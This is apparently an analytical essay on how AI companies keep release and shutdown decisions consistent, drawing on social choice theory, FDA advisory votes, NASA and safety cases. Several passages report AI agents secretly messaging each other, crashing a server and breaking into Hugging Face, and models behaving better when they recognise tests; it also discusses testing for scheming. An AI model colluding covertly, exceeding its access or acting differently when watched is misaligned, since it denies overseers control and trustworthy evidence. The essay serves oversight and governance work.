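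Each safe return gave NASA some evidence that foam strikes were survivable, but only weak evidence about the worst case. The Board identified six earlier flights on which foam had come off that ramp. Six harmless events are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance of disaster as high as 39% each time. For ten harmless releases of an AI model, the figure is 26%. A direct test would have been more informative. When investigators fired foam at a wing panel after the accident, it made a hole about 16 inches (40 cm) across.

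The danger to the space shuttle Columbia looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. Organisations that run complicated machines have to tolerate many small irregularities, most of which never hurt anyone. One useful warning sign is that people start to classify the same kind of event differently.

Bonta's office claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. It would be worth checking whether the company treated the early cases as emergencies and later ones as routine, much as NASA did with foam strikes on the shuttle. If OpenAI noticed most of the cases only when it searched its records after July, it had a monitoring problem instead. The pauses of August and September suggest that by then, at least, it no longer considered such incidents normal.

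Comparing each model with its predecessor makes it easier for standards to slip unnoticed. If each new model gives a would-be attacker 10% more help than the one before, no single increase may seem meaningful, but after eight models the help has more than doubled. OpenAI guards against this in part of its framework by using the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for measuring help with known biological and chemical threats. The simplest rule that seemed to explain its releases of Astra models was that a new model must behave no worse than the one it replaces. That rule has no fixed baseline, so if reviewers accept "about as well" each time, behaviour can decline a little with every release.

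### Telling drift from learning

A company that releases a model it once held back may have let its standards drift, or it may have learned something new about the model. To tell which, one can ask whether the old panel would have changed its decision given the new evidence, and how the new panel would have decided given only the old evidence.

| | Old evidence | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old panel | Hold | ? |
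| New panel | ? | Release |

The company had a good enough reason to reverse its decision to hold the model if the old panel would also have released it on the new evidence. Otherwise, the new evidence wasn't enough, and the change of people or standard made the difference.

In the example of the nine reviewers, suppose a new test lowers the estimated risk from 6% to 5.5% in the same month that the two strictest reviewers leave. The company releases the model and truthfully announces that its safety results have improved. But the original nine would still have voted five to four against release at 5.5%, and would have voted five to four for it only if the test had lowered the estimate to 5%. The seven remaining reviewers would have released the model even without the new test, so both the company and a critic who blamed the departures would be partly right.

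Former members can sometimes take the test themselves, if the company gives them the file without the new verdict. They will need all the new evidence, including the near misses. NASA's engineers from 1981 might also have relaxed if they had seen only a list of safe landings. They said they would have hesitated to launch the first flight if they had known about the debris. This is at least a partial answer to the test, since NASA kept launching after learning of it.

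The test works less well for a promise. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he expected to hear a persuasive reason to change course. Someone who promises to stop regardless of competitors likewise expects that competition will later seem a good reason to continue. A reason that seems good now must therefore also be one that the people who made the promise would have accepted as an exception. Karnofsky, who helped invent such policies, says they allowed for escape clauses from the start, and METR's original proposal did include one for when less careful rivals rush ahead. But the employees who spoke of a mast apparently didn't mention it, so the answer for Anthropic depends on which of these people count as the old panel.

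## How AI companies differ from states and committees

States and committees also change their members and standards, but a company's leaders have far more control over who decides. They hire the staff, appoint the advisers and can dismiss either. They can also stop a panel from contradicting itself simply by letting one person decide. Researchers developed most of the theory in the earlier examples for voters, legislatures and committees, so it may apply only partly to a company.

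### The three compared

The entries below are typical, and individual cases vary a lot. The middle column describes an independent expert committee, such as one that reviews medical research.

| | Democratic state | Expert committee | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Voters, and officials who win elections or appointments | Members appointed for their expertise | Staff and advisers chosen by the company's leaders |
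| Who can remove them | Voters can remove politicians; the law protects judges | The body that appointed them | Leaders can dismiss staff; the board can dismiss the chief executive |
| Final decision-maker | Several institutions share power | A majority, though its verdict may only be advice | Usually the chief executive, sometimes the board |
| Reasons and precedents | Courts publish reasons and usually follow earlier rulings | Minutes or votes are often public, but earlier cases rarely bind | Some reasons for releases are public, but few for refusals |
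| Protection for dissent | Secret ballots, opposition parties, published dissents by judges | Members usually have their main job elsewhere | The dissenter's employer is the company itself |
| Leaving | Hard, because it means emigrating | Easy | Fairly easy, but it ends any influence from inside |
| Who can reverse a decision | Courts, or voters at the next election | The body it advises, or an appeal panel | Courts and some regulators; at OpenAI, also the nonprofit's safety committee |

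States get much of their consistency from courts. A judge who departs from an earlier ruling normally has to explain why the new case is different, and the losing side can quote the earlier ruling. OpenAI documents its advisory group's reasoning, but critics can't cite a refusal to sign off if they haven't seen it. Outside the courts, states can be inconsistent, since a new government may repeal laws the last one passed.

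When critics leave an AI company, its sign-off decisions may look more consistent only because fewer people are left to object. By contrast, citizens who lose a vote mostly stay in the country and vote again.

Outsiders have little power to stop a release. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that the ability to build AI systems, the ability to check them and the authority to stop them belong to different people. They write that at most AI companies, an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything.

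OpenAI is a partial exception, because its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. The restructuring agreements give the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. But the contract isn't public, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have any dedicated staff.

### Who reviews the people at the top

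In an ordinary hierarchy, everyone answers to someone except the person at the top. Bendor and Swistak, in *On Accountability and Hierarchy*, prove that if every person and every group must answer to somebody, there must be a chain of review in each direction between any two people.

A list of everyone who reviews one employee's work, directly or indirectly, would include people such as her manager, the chief executive and the board. Anyone who reviews the work of someone on the list also indirectly reviews hers, so they are on the list too. The people on the list therefore answer to nobody outside it. If every group that leaves someone out has to answer to an outsider, the list must include everyone.

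In a democracy, officials govern the voters, and the voters can use elections to remove the politicians those officials answer to. Bendor and Swistak argue that societies can't keep adding experts to review other experts, so non-experts have to judge them at some point (Stanford Graduate School of Business, *Why the Experts Should Answer to the Amateurs*).

At OpenAI, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. But as of September 2026 the two boards had almost the same members, so most of the directors answered largely to themselves. Zico Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, and the restructuring agreements required a second by late October. The agreements also require leaders of both organisations to meet regularly with the attorney general's office. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are elected, so this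 gives voters a weak connection to OpenAI's oversight.

This kind of accountability doesn't guarantee consistency. Voters may punish one government for being too cautious and the next for being reckless. But someone who can remove the decision-maker can also demand to know why two similar cases had different outcomes.

### One person with the last word

A single decision-maker with a coherent ranking of the options avoids the cycles in Arrow's theorem. This solution is usually unacceptable for a state. Boettke and Leeson note in *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making* that both Hayek and Arrow considered replacing many wills with one incompatible with a free society. The objection is weaker for a company because its employees can resign. It still has some force because the people a dangerous model might harm can't escape the risk by resigning.

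In *Horizontal dilemmas* (1992), the political scientist Gary Miller writes that dictatorship is a good way to combine conflicting preferences but may be a very poor way to judge difficult questions. He cites Machiavelli's advice that a prince should let people know the truth won't offend him, because even an absolute ruler depends on what others tell him.

Suppose a team of specialists is right about a technical question 90% of the time, and the chief executive, judging it independently, is right 70% of the time. They disagree when the team is right and the executive is wrong (0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the time) or the reverse (0.1 × 0.7 = 7%), so the team is right in about 79% of disagreements. If the executive always overrules the team, the company's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%.

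A sensible executive will therefore let specialists decide many questions in their own fields. Miller argues that this inevitably spreads political power through a firm, since no one person can know enough to direct everyone else. The executive may keep formal authority over decisions while the specialists make most of them.

### Two expert teams and a release that neither prefers

The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that giving just two members of a group one decision each can lead to an outcome that everyone in the group likes less than another available one. In his example, Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides whether to read it himself, Prude refuses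 and Lewd reads it, even though both would have preferred Prude to read it.

In 1985, Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller applied this result to bureaucracies, where experts have authority over questions in their fields. Suppose a company's misuse team checks customers' identities, so it decides whether releasing the model to vetted users is better than holding it. The safeguards team runs the filters on the public product, so it decides whether releasing the model publicly is better than holding it.

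| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Hold | Vetted | Public | Vetted or hold? |
| Safeguards | Vetted | Public | Hold | Public or hold? |

The misuse team thinks some dangerous customers would pass its checks, so it blocks the release to vetted users. The safeguards team trusts its filters and allows the public release. The company releases the model to everyone, although both teams would have preferred to limit it to vetted users.

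Each team made a reasonable decision in its own field, and nobody held a vote. But the company's preferences now form a cycle: it prefers a hold to a vetted release, a vetted release to a public one (because both teams do), and a public release to a hold.

Sen proved that no method of choosing among three or more options can always meet these three conditions:

- It works for every combination of coherent individual rankings.
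- It never chooses an option if everyone prefers another available one.
- At least two people or teams can each settle the choice between at least one pair of options.

The company could fix this case by swapping the teams' questions. The safeguards team would then prefer a vetted release to a hold, the misuse team would prefer a hold to a public release, and the company would choose the vetted release. But the same problem would return if the teams had each other's rankings.

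This conflict needn't be common. Two teams can rank three options in 36 combinations, and only two of those produce a cycle when the questions are divided as in the table. If all combinations were equally likely, which is again doubtful, a cycle would occur 5.6% of the time, which happens to be the same rate as for three teams voting by majority.

Experts who judge facts can produce a similar contradiction. *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2004) extends Sen's result to groups that let members or subgroups decide the statements they know most about. Under plausible conditions, giving two members or subgroups this right conflicts with the principle that the group should accept any statement that all its members accept.

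For example, suppose a capability team decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a safeguards team decides whether the current safeguards are sufficient. Both accept that a model over the threshold needs stronger safeguards than the current ones. The capability team finds that the model has crossed the threshold. The safeguards team privately doubts this and finds the current safeguards sufficient. Each team's views are consistent, but the company has accepted three statements that can't all be true.

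It is unclear how closely any AI company fits these examples. OpenAI's chief executive can formally overrule every team on a release, so no team has the binding authority that Sen's theorem requires. The theorem still matters if the executive almost always accepts what each team decides about its own field. There seems to be no public case in which such deference produced a release that every team disliked.

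### What an attentive executive can repair

An executive who sees both teams' full rankings can rule out the public release, because both teams prefer a vetted one. But the executive then has to overrule one team. Choosing the vetted release overrules the misuse team on customer checks, and choosing a hold overrules the safeguards team on whether the filters are good enough for the public.

Having an executive settle decisions does little harm if it happens only when the teams' decisions conflict. It does more harm if specialists learn that the executive will decide anyway and put less work into their judgments, or exaggerate them.

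The misuse team could also resolve the conflict on its own. If it expects a public release, it can approve the vetted release, which it considers less bad. This improves the outcome, but the team is then on record as approving an option it considers worse than a hold. Anyone who later reads the file to learn whether the customer checks were good enough will be misled.

The executive also has to find out what the teams think. Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering* describes how information gets lost or garbled as people summarise it for their managers, who summarise it again for theirs. If each of three summaries has a 10% chance of leaving out the crucial test result, it reaches the executive only 73% of the time. Getting clarification also takes longer when the executive can't speak to the experts directly.

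An executive who always follows the majority of their direct subordinates may still end up following a small minority of the staff. Suppose every manager has three subordinates and accepts whatever two of them recommend. With four levels below the executive, 16 of the 81 people at the bottom can determine the recommendation that reaches the top, if they are in the right places.

More central control can make reports less honest. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, model a company whose division managers know their own conditions best and care most about their own results. As coordination becomes more important, the managers communicate better with each other but worse with headquarters, so letting the managers decide can be better even when coordination matters a great deal. Safety teams aren't competing divisions, so the result may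 not apply to them, but it is a reason to have the two teams talk to each other before they report to the executive.

Other solutions limit when experts have the last word. Saari and Petron suggest letting someone settle a question only if the choice does not impose "strong negative externalities" on others. This works well for personal freedoms but less well for safety teams, which would have little reason to exist if they could refuse only when no other team strongly objected. For example, when the misuse team blocks the vetted release in favour of a hold, it chooses the safeguards team's last choice over its first.

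Teams can also defer to each other. In the threshold example, the safeguards team could remove the contradiction by accepting the capability team's finding and concluding that the current safeguards are insufficient. But a team that always defers can't catch the other team's mistakes.

A company can also try to change what its teams want. Miller (1992), in *Hidden action in hierarchies*, argues that this is the only way for a hierarchy to combine efficiency, coherent rankings and even a little delegation. A company might hire people with similar attitudes to risk, or reward both teams for the same outcome. That would reduce conflicts, but it would also remove some of the reason for having separate teams. Rewards tied to a successful launch could make both teams consistently too lenient.

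### How often the FDA overrules its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a structure somewhat like OpenAI's. It asks committees of outside experts whether to approve a drug, but it doesn't have to follow their advice. The meetings are open to the public by law, and the FDA publishes the votes, so researchers can count how often the agency disagrees with its committees.

In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021. They excluded meetings without a relevant vote, ties and some other cases, then compared the remaining 298 votes with the FDA's actions up to November 2022. The FDA had followed 262 of the votes (88%) and departed from 36 (12%).

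| | FDA more permissive than advisers | FDA stricter than advisers |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 20 | 5 |
| New uses for approved drugs | 3 | 3 |
| Safety measures | 3 | 0 |
| Withdrawal of accelerated approvals | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 26 | 10 |

The FDA went against its advisers much more often when they opposed a new drug than when they supported one. It approved 142 of the 147 drugs they supported (97%) and 20 of the 60 they opposed (33%).

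Not all of these differences were cases of the FDA overruling its advisers on the same evidence. When the FDA approved a drug after a negative vote, it took a median of 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive vote, and new trial results may have arrived during the longer wait. One year after the vote, the FDA had approved eight of 66 drugs with negative votes and had still not approved 22 of 149 with positive votes. At that point, most of the differences were cases where the FDA had been stricter than its advisers, although some of the 22 drugs were only delayed.

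This probably helps explain why an earlier study reached a different conclusion. It covered votes from 2008 to 2015, followed outcomes for a year, and found that the FDA departed from its advisers' advice 22% of the time, usually to be stricter. Whether the FDA appears more cautious or more permissive than its advisers depends partly on how long a study follows the outcomes.

The FDA usually didn't ask its advisers to review the new evidence before it approved a drug they had opposed. It brought eight new drugs back for a second vote. Six committees changed from no to yes, and the other two voted yes both times. The FDA then approved all eight. This suggests that advisers change their minds, though the agency may have chosen cases where it expected them to.

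High agreement also doesn't prove that advisers have much influence. Daval and colleagues note that advisers may persuade the agency, predict what it was going to do anyway, or sit on a panel it arranged to favour its preferred decision. The agency also decides when to ask for advice. It held 50 of these meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021, so it could follow most of the advice it received while asking for much less.

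*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a later review, interprets the missing second votes as a way for the FDA to protect its reputation and avoid scrutiny. That is possible, but the voting records can't show a motive, and the expense and delay of second meetings could also explain the missing votes.

Another study, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found that the FDA's actions matched about 85% of 88 committee recommendations. It covers some of the same years, so it isn't independent confirmation. Half of the participants were temporary members. Their majority view matched the FDA's action in 87.5% of cases, compared with 80.7% for permanent members, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

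For an AI company, the most important rate is how often leaders release a model after their advisers recommend a hold. The overall rate of agreement is less informative, because if an advisory group supports 95 of 100 releases, a chief executive who approves everything without reading the advice will agree with the group 95% of the time. Neither rate is public for OpenAI.

### Problems that nobody brings to the meeting

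In the cases discussed so far, the people involved knew which question they were answering. In 1972, Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen described a less orderly process. Their *garbage can model* was meant for organisations such as universities, where goals are vague, nobody fully understands which methods work, and different people attend different meetings.

In the garbage can model, problems, possible solutions, people and occasions for making a decision arrive more or less independently. An organisation's decisions depend on which of these happen to arrive together, much as the contents of a garbage can depend on what people threw away that day.

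People make decisions in three ways. In *resolution*, they work on a problem until they solve it. In *oversight*, they decide quickly, before anyone has raised the problem. In *flight*, the problem moves to another decision, and people then make the original decision without solving it. In computer simulations of the model, oversight and flight were common, and important decisions were less likely than minor ones to solve problems.

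The weeks before the attack on Hugging Face partly fit this pattern. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 that supposedly separate agents were exchanging messages, but didn't understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it, which happened to wipe the agents' message board, and restarted the evaluations on 7 July.

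OpenAI fixed the broken server but not the problem with the agents that broke it. This looks like oversight in Cohen, March and Olsen's sense. But staff may have misjudged the evidence, and one person in charge of everything could have made the same mistake. The garbage can model would be a better explanation if people who understood the danger were absent when others decided to restart. The two employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring might be an example, but it isn't public whether anyone consulted them in July.

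This problem should be less common in formal release reviews, because companies decide beforehand which reports and people they need. In the simulations, decisions resolved problems more often when problems couldn't easily move between decisions. Internal tests probably fit the garbage can model better, because they are frequent, staff have less time for each one, and the danger may not fall within anyone's job.

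### Can a company have a single will?

In *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations*, the philosopher Daniel Little doubts that organisations can think and act with the unity of a person. He argues that a person forms one set of beliefs and tries to avoid actions that defeat each other. An organisation combines beliefs from departments that use different methods, and interested parties inside and outside it bias those beliefs towards their own interests. Its departments can pursue plans that undermine each other, and its goals can change quickly as people gain or lose power. Even when its leaders have a clear plan, the people responsible for carrying it out may do something else.

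By analogy with Arrow's theorem, Little suggests that no design can guarantee a high degree of consistency in a large organisation. The analogy is not a proof, and the claim is modest, because a design could prevent most contradictions without guaranteeing a high degree of consistency.

Christian List and Philip Pettit are more optimistic in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, arguing that a group can be a rational agent if it has goals, forms beliefs about its situation and acts on both in a reasonably coherent way. Their theorem shows that a group can't always stay coherent by taking a majority vote on every question. Members have to compare new judgments with what the group has already accepted and revise something when the two conflict.

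The panel's majorities accepted the misuse safeguards and the alignment evidence but opposed the release. Its members could vote on one statement at a time and record the results. When they reached the release, they would see that their vote contradicted the earlier results. They could then reopen the question of alignment, or accept the release even though most of them opposed it. Either way, the panel's final position would be coherent but would differ from the majority view on at least one question.

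The result may depend on which judgments the members are willing to reopen, and a chair could influence that. The panel's coherence also has a drawback, because people may feel less bound by a conclusion that most of them rejected. List and Pettit still have a good answer to the claim that contradictory majorities make a rational group impossible.

The two views are largely compatible. Little describes how organisations usually behave, while List and Pettit describe how one could behave with suitable procedures and members who follow them. A company could make coherent decisions about releases, where it has a formal process, and much less coherent ones about internal tests.

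OpenAI provides some evidence for each view. In August 2026 it recognised that its Preparedness Framework no longer met its needs and began to rewrite it, as a group agent should. But its directors have described the nonprofit's role differently. Kolter testified that his committee, which belongs to the nonprofit, had delayed models. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may have been speaking loosely.

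## Designing a review that gives consistent answers

A company can reduce most causes of inconsistency with ordinary measures, many of which other industries have used for decades. No procedure removes every cause, and fixing one can make another worse.

### Written judgments before discussion

If reviewers talk before they write anything down, a confident first speaker can sway the others, and a chair may take silence for agreement, as NASA's managers did before the Challenger launch. To prevent this, each reviewer can read the file alone and record a verdict, an estimate of the risk and the main reason for the verdict. The panel then discusses the differences. Members may change their verdicts, but they write down what changed their minds.

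Averaging cancels errors only if the errors differ. In the earlier example of Ada, Ben and Cleo, the variance due to noise was about 2.17. If five such reviewers judge separately, the variance of their average judgment is a fifth of that, about 0.43. If hearing the chair first gives their errors a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is three times as high, at 2.17 × (0.5 + 0.5/5), or about 1.30.

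It makes sense for release reviewers to write down their judgments before discussing them. In an experiment that Jan Lorenz and colleagues published in 2011, 144 students in Zurich answered factual questions several times, some of them after seeing other people's answers. Those students' answers moved closer together, but the group did not become more accurate. The students had little evidence to give each other, whereas a release reviewer may have noticed a failed test that the others missed, so it makes sense to keep the discussion.

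Reviewers who have written down their first view may defend it out of pride. Written doubts can also become evidence in a lawsuit, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to discourage reviewers from recording them. Separate judgments don't help if every reviewer reads a file with the same mistake in it.

### Questions and pass marks fixed in advance

A chair can sway a divided panel by choosing the order of the questions, and people can lower a standard if they set it after seeing the results. A company can guard against both by writing down, before the final tests, which options the panel will consider, what scores it requires and whether it will vote on the reasons or on the release itself. Reviewers then rank all the options at once.

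Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to medicine, where researchers state before a trial what will count as success. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large, publicly funded US trials of treatments for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, when advance registration became standard, reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other things about the trials may also have changed, but the drop is large enough to suggest that many researchers had been choosing their measure of success after the trial.

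A pass mark needs a margin for chance. Suppose a filter has to block at least 95% of dangerous requests, and it blocks 382 of 400 in a test, or 95.5%. If 95.5% is its true rate, the filter would still fall short of 95% in about a quarter of repeat tests. The company can require the lower end of the margin of error to meet the mark, or run more tests.

Some models also recognise that they are being tested and behave better because of it. OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning therefore suggest tracking this and setting thresholds that block a run, according to The Indian Express.

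Fixed thresholds work badly for problems that nobody expected. Anthropic's thresholds for automated research stopped being informative once Claude Opus 4.6 reached them, and GPT-6.1 Astra's faults lay outside the three abilities for which OpenAI had thresholds. Reviewers therefore need a way to object on grounds the thresholds don't cover. This adds judgment to the review, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rules only move judgment to the people who define and measure the trigger.

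On 30 November, OpenAI proposed thresholds for the whole industry. According to the Turkish news outlet Anews, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests placing models on a common scale by combining other tests with *perplexity*, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting how a text continues. Companies that use the same text should get comparable figures. But two models with the same perplexity can differ in how readily they deceive people, so the measure seems better suited to deciding when a review is due than to deciding whether the model passes.

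### A single argument for the whole release

A panel can approve every report on a model without anyone asking whether the total risk is acceptable. Safety cases, the written arguments that OpenAI now requires for some research jobs, are meant to prevent this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to a given context, so a case for releasing a model to vetted businesses wouldn't cover a public release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using them for decisions about development as well as deployment.

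The author starts with one claim, such as "releasing this model to vetted businesses carries an acceptable risk", and breaks it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. For frontier AI, the main argument is usually one of three:

- the model is unable to do serious harm
- safeguards would prevent the harm even if it were able
- the model is unlikely to attempt it

Reviewing the arguments together can expose a shared assumption that separate teams, each reviewing one argument, might miss. Suppose harm requires all three arguments to be wrong, and reviewers estimate the chance of error at 30% for the argument from inability, 10% for the one about safeguards and 20% for the one about the model's intentions. If the errors are independent, the risk is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.6%. But a model that recognises tests could hide both its abilities and its intentions. In the worst case, the inability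 argument is wrong whenever the intentions argument is, and the risk is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%.

OpenAI's September guidelines cover more than the argument itself. According to thezvi, they list approvals by the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist, and call for dissents in the form of *pre-mortems*, in which people imagine that a run has gone wrong and explain why. They also cover pausing, rolling back to an earlier version and stating the residual risk. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

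thezvi thinks the full list would be far better than current practice but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would like approvals from the board and from technical staff too, so that they don't all come from one level of management. He would also count an attempt by the model as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right for consistency, because otherwise the same behaviour by a model is an incident or a non-event depending on which safeguard happened to be working.

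The people who write a safety case usually want it approved. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway, because it had flown for some 30 years. A company can reduce this risk by having a second team write the strongest case against release, much as Anthropic had one team criticise another's evidence on Opus 4.6. This takes skilled people's time, and the critics may be too lenient with colleagues they work with every week.

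### Releasing, stopping and restarting

A company needs different rules for releasing an AI system and stopping it. Requiring unanimity protects the public before a launch, but afterwards it would let a single person block the shutdown of a dangerous system. The company can instead require several people to approve a release but let any one of a few named people stop a system. Toyota lets any worker on its assembly line pull a cord that halts production, and forbids managers to punish them for it.

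A time limit on stops makes it practical to let one person stop a service alone. Suppose three people have this power and each uses it wrongly in 5% of months. The company can then expect about 1.8 wrongful stops a year. If every stop lasts until someone proves the service safe, which might take six weeks, customers lose the service for about 11 weeks a year. If another person reviews each stop within 48 hours and lifts the mistaken ones, customers lose it for less than four days a year.

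The company also has to choose what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, and a fast right of appeal. Presumably the system restarts if that body doesn't act. This protects the company from an objection that nobody ever reconsiders, but it also means the system can restart just because the review was slow. For a training run with dangerous abilities, staying off until someone decides is probably the better default.

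After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI assessed workloads individually before letting them resume and moved safety and alignment work to secured environments first, according to Help Net Security. This is more precise than restarting everything at once, but it produces many small sign-offs, which will be inconsistent unless the assessors use the same criteria. Under its alarm rule, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to show that it is false, so an activity could run for an hour before anyone has to pause it.

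A company can't rely on a stop that it has never tried. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, and a drill might have revealed the fault. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to show that someone has used the stop or tested it in front of an independent observer, or to admit that neither has happened. They also warn that people may not use a power they hold. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

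### A named owner and the people who check

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff advised that stopping a suspicious evaluation "was not required", and it isn't public who was responsible for letting it continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person, not a committee, to own every consequential decision. Before anyone acts on a decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, who made the decision, and whether the decision could still be undone. It would later add the outcome. The rule would also cover earlier choices that shape a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

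Personal responsibility can make people too defensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. A manager whose name is on every release might similarly hold back good models, or avoid any decision that a lawyer hasn't approved. They propose judging the process rather than the outcome, by asking whether the decision's owner disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. A company would find it hard to keep to that after a disaster, when the public wants someone to blame.

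The owner also needs people to check them. Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, has proposed that AI companies adopt the *three lines of defence* that many other industries use:

- Research and product managers own the risks that their work creates.
- Risk and compliance staff advise these managers and challenge them.
- Internal auditors examine whether the other two are doing their jobs, and report to the board instead of to senior management.

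In a separate article on internal audit, Schuett argued that auditors would give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and could be a point of contact for whistleblowers. He acknowledged that they add friction, that senior management can capture them, and that they are only useful if they can recognise bad practice. Their main advantage for consistency is that they could compare decisions across teams and years. But audits usually take place after the decision, so auditors are more likely to find inconsistent releases than to prevent them.

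Internal use of models needs its own owners and checks, since OpenAI's rules leave room for sign-offs on internal use to bypass the Safety Advisory Group. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, recommend an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. Between them, the two bodies would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's policies through technical monitoring and human review. Before any employee used a model, the company would test it for *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The company would also limit access to those who need the model.

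Stix and colleagues, including Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI later dismissed, wrote the proposal at Apollo Research more than a year before the break-in at Hugging Face. They based it on laws and on practices in other industries, such as controls on dangerous pathogens, and acknowledged that outsiders know little about how AI companies use their own models. OpenAI now does part of what they proposed: it requires a safety review before internal deployment and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. Members of a dedicated board would have no other model to launch that week. But the board would also give product teams another place to send requests, and they might learn which board is easier to persuade.

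### A register of decisions and dissents

A company can keep a searchable register of every sign-off, refusal and stop, with the test results, pass marks, reasons and any dissent. Reviewers can then use past decisions much as courts use precedents, and a panel that wants to depart from one has to explain what makes the new case different.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an outside supervisor keep the full record. The public would see a summary of who owned each decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The supervisor would keep the challengers' names private so that a junior employee could object without being penalized. They think the most informative figure is how many decisions changed after a challenge. The number of stops is harder to interpret, since many stops can result from either watchful reviewers or poor work beforehand.

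A register preserves mistakes as well as good judgment. If a panel was too lenient in March, a product team can cite that decision in June. Reviewers should therefore be free to overrule a precedent openly, as courts sometimes do. People may also write less frankly if they know that a regulator could read their words. A detailed record of a model's weaknesses would also be useful to an attacker.

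### Fixed terms and protected dissent

If leaders can replace reviewers whenever they like, they can change the verdicts without changing the rules. Longer, staggered terms slow this down but don't prevent it, so who appoints the reviewers matters about as much as how long they serve. In the earlier example, nine reviewers had risk limits from 1% to 9%. Suppose three of the nine seats come up each year. If the members with limits of 2%, 5% and 8% leave and the company's leaders appoint three people with limits of 9%, the median limit rises from 5% to 7% that year. If the board instead fills one of those three seats with someone whose limit is 2%, the median rises only to 6%.

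Fixed terms also make it harder to remove reviewers who have stopped paying attention. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that outside supervisors serve fixed terms, declare their interests, and observe a waiting period before taking a job at the company.

Reviewers can also lose their independence through an ordinary reorganisation. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* notes that OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice president, the second such move in less than two years. If the Head of Safety and the research lead both answer to the same executive, their two approvals of a safety case may provide little more assurance than one.

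Dissenters need more protection than a promise that they won't be dismissed. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic let staff report breaches anonymously, promised rules against retaliation, and let staff take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board. It also ruled out non-disparagement agreements that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

A company can also appoint someone to disagree. For four centuries, the Catholic Church had an official, the devil's advocate, who argued against each candidate for sainthood. The Church stripped the office of its power in 1983, and Rosenbacke and colleagues note that canonisations then rose sharply. But the pope who made that change may have wanted more saints anyway, which could also explain the rise. Colleagues may also discount an appointed critic, as President Johnson's officials did with their resident opponent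 of the Vietnam War.

### A second panel for some cases

A noise audit uses old files, whereas a second panel can review a live case without knowing what the first panel decided. Comparing the two decisions shows whether the verdict depends on who reviews the case, while there is still time to act.

The company should choose which cases get a second review at random, before the first panel reports. Granting a second review only when the product team appeals against a hold lets more unsafe models through. For example, if each panel independently passes 20% of unsafe models and the team appeals every hold, 36% get through.

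Duplicating the reviews of three releases a year would reveal little. If two panels disagree on 23% of cases in the long run, as the NeurIPS committees did, there is a 46% chance that they would agree on all three. Safety cases for individual research jobs are likely to be far more numerous, and they contain fewer commercial secrets than those for a major launch. A sample of 20 would almost certainly include at least one disagreement. The main difficulty is that expert time is scarce, because the people best able to judge a model have often helped to build it.

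### Outside assessors and the power to stop

OpenAI's November agreements with METR and three other outside groups should improve the evidence, since outsiders had already found weaknesses that the company's own checks missed. But the four groups have unusually good access and can only report what they find, so their role is in effect advisory.

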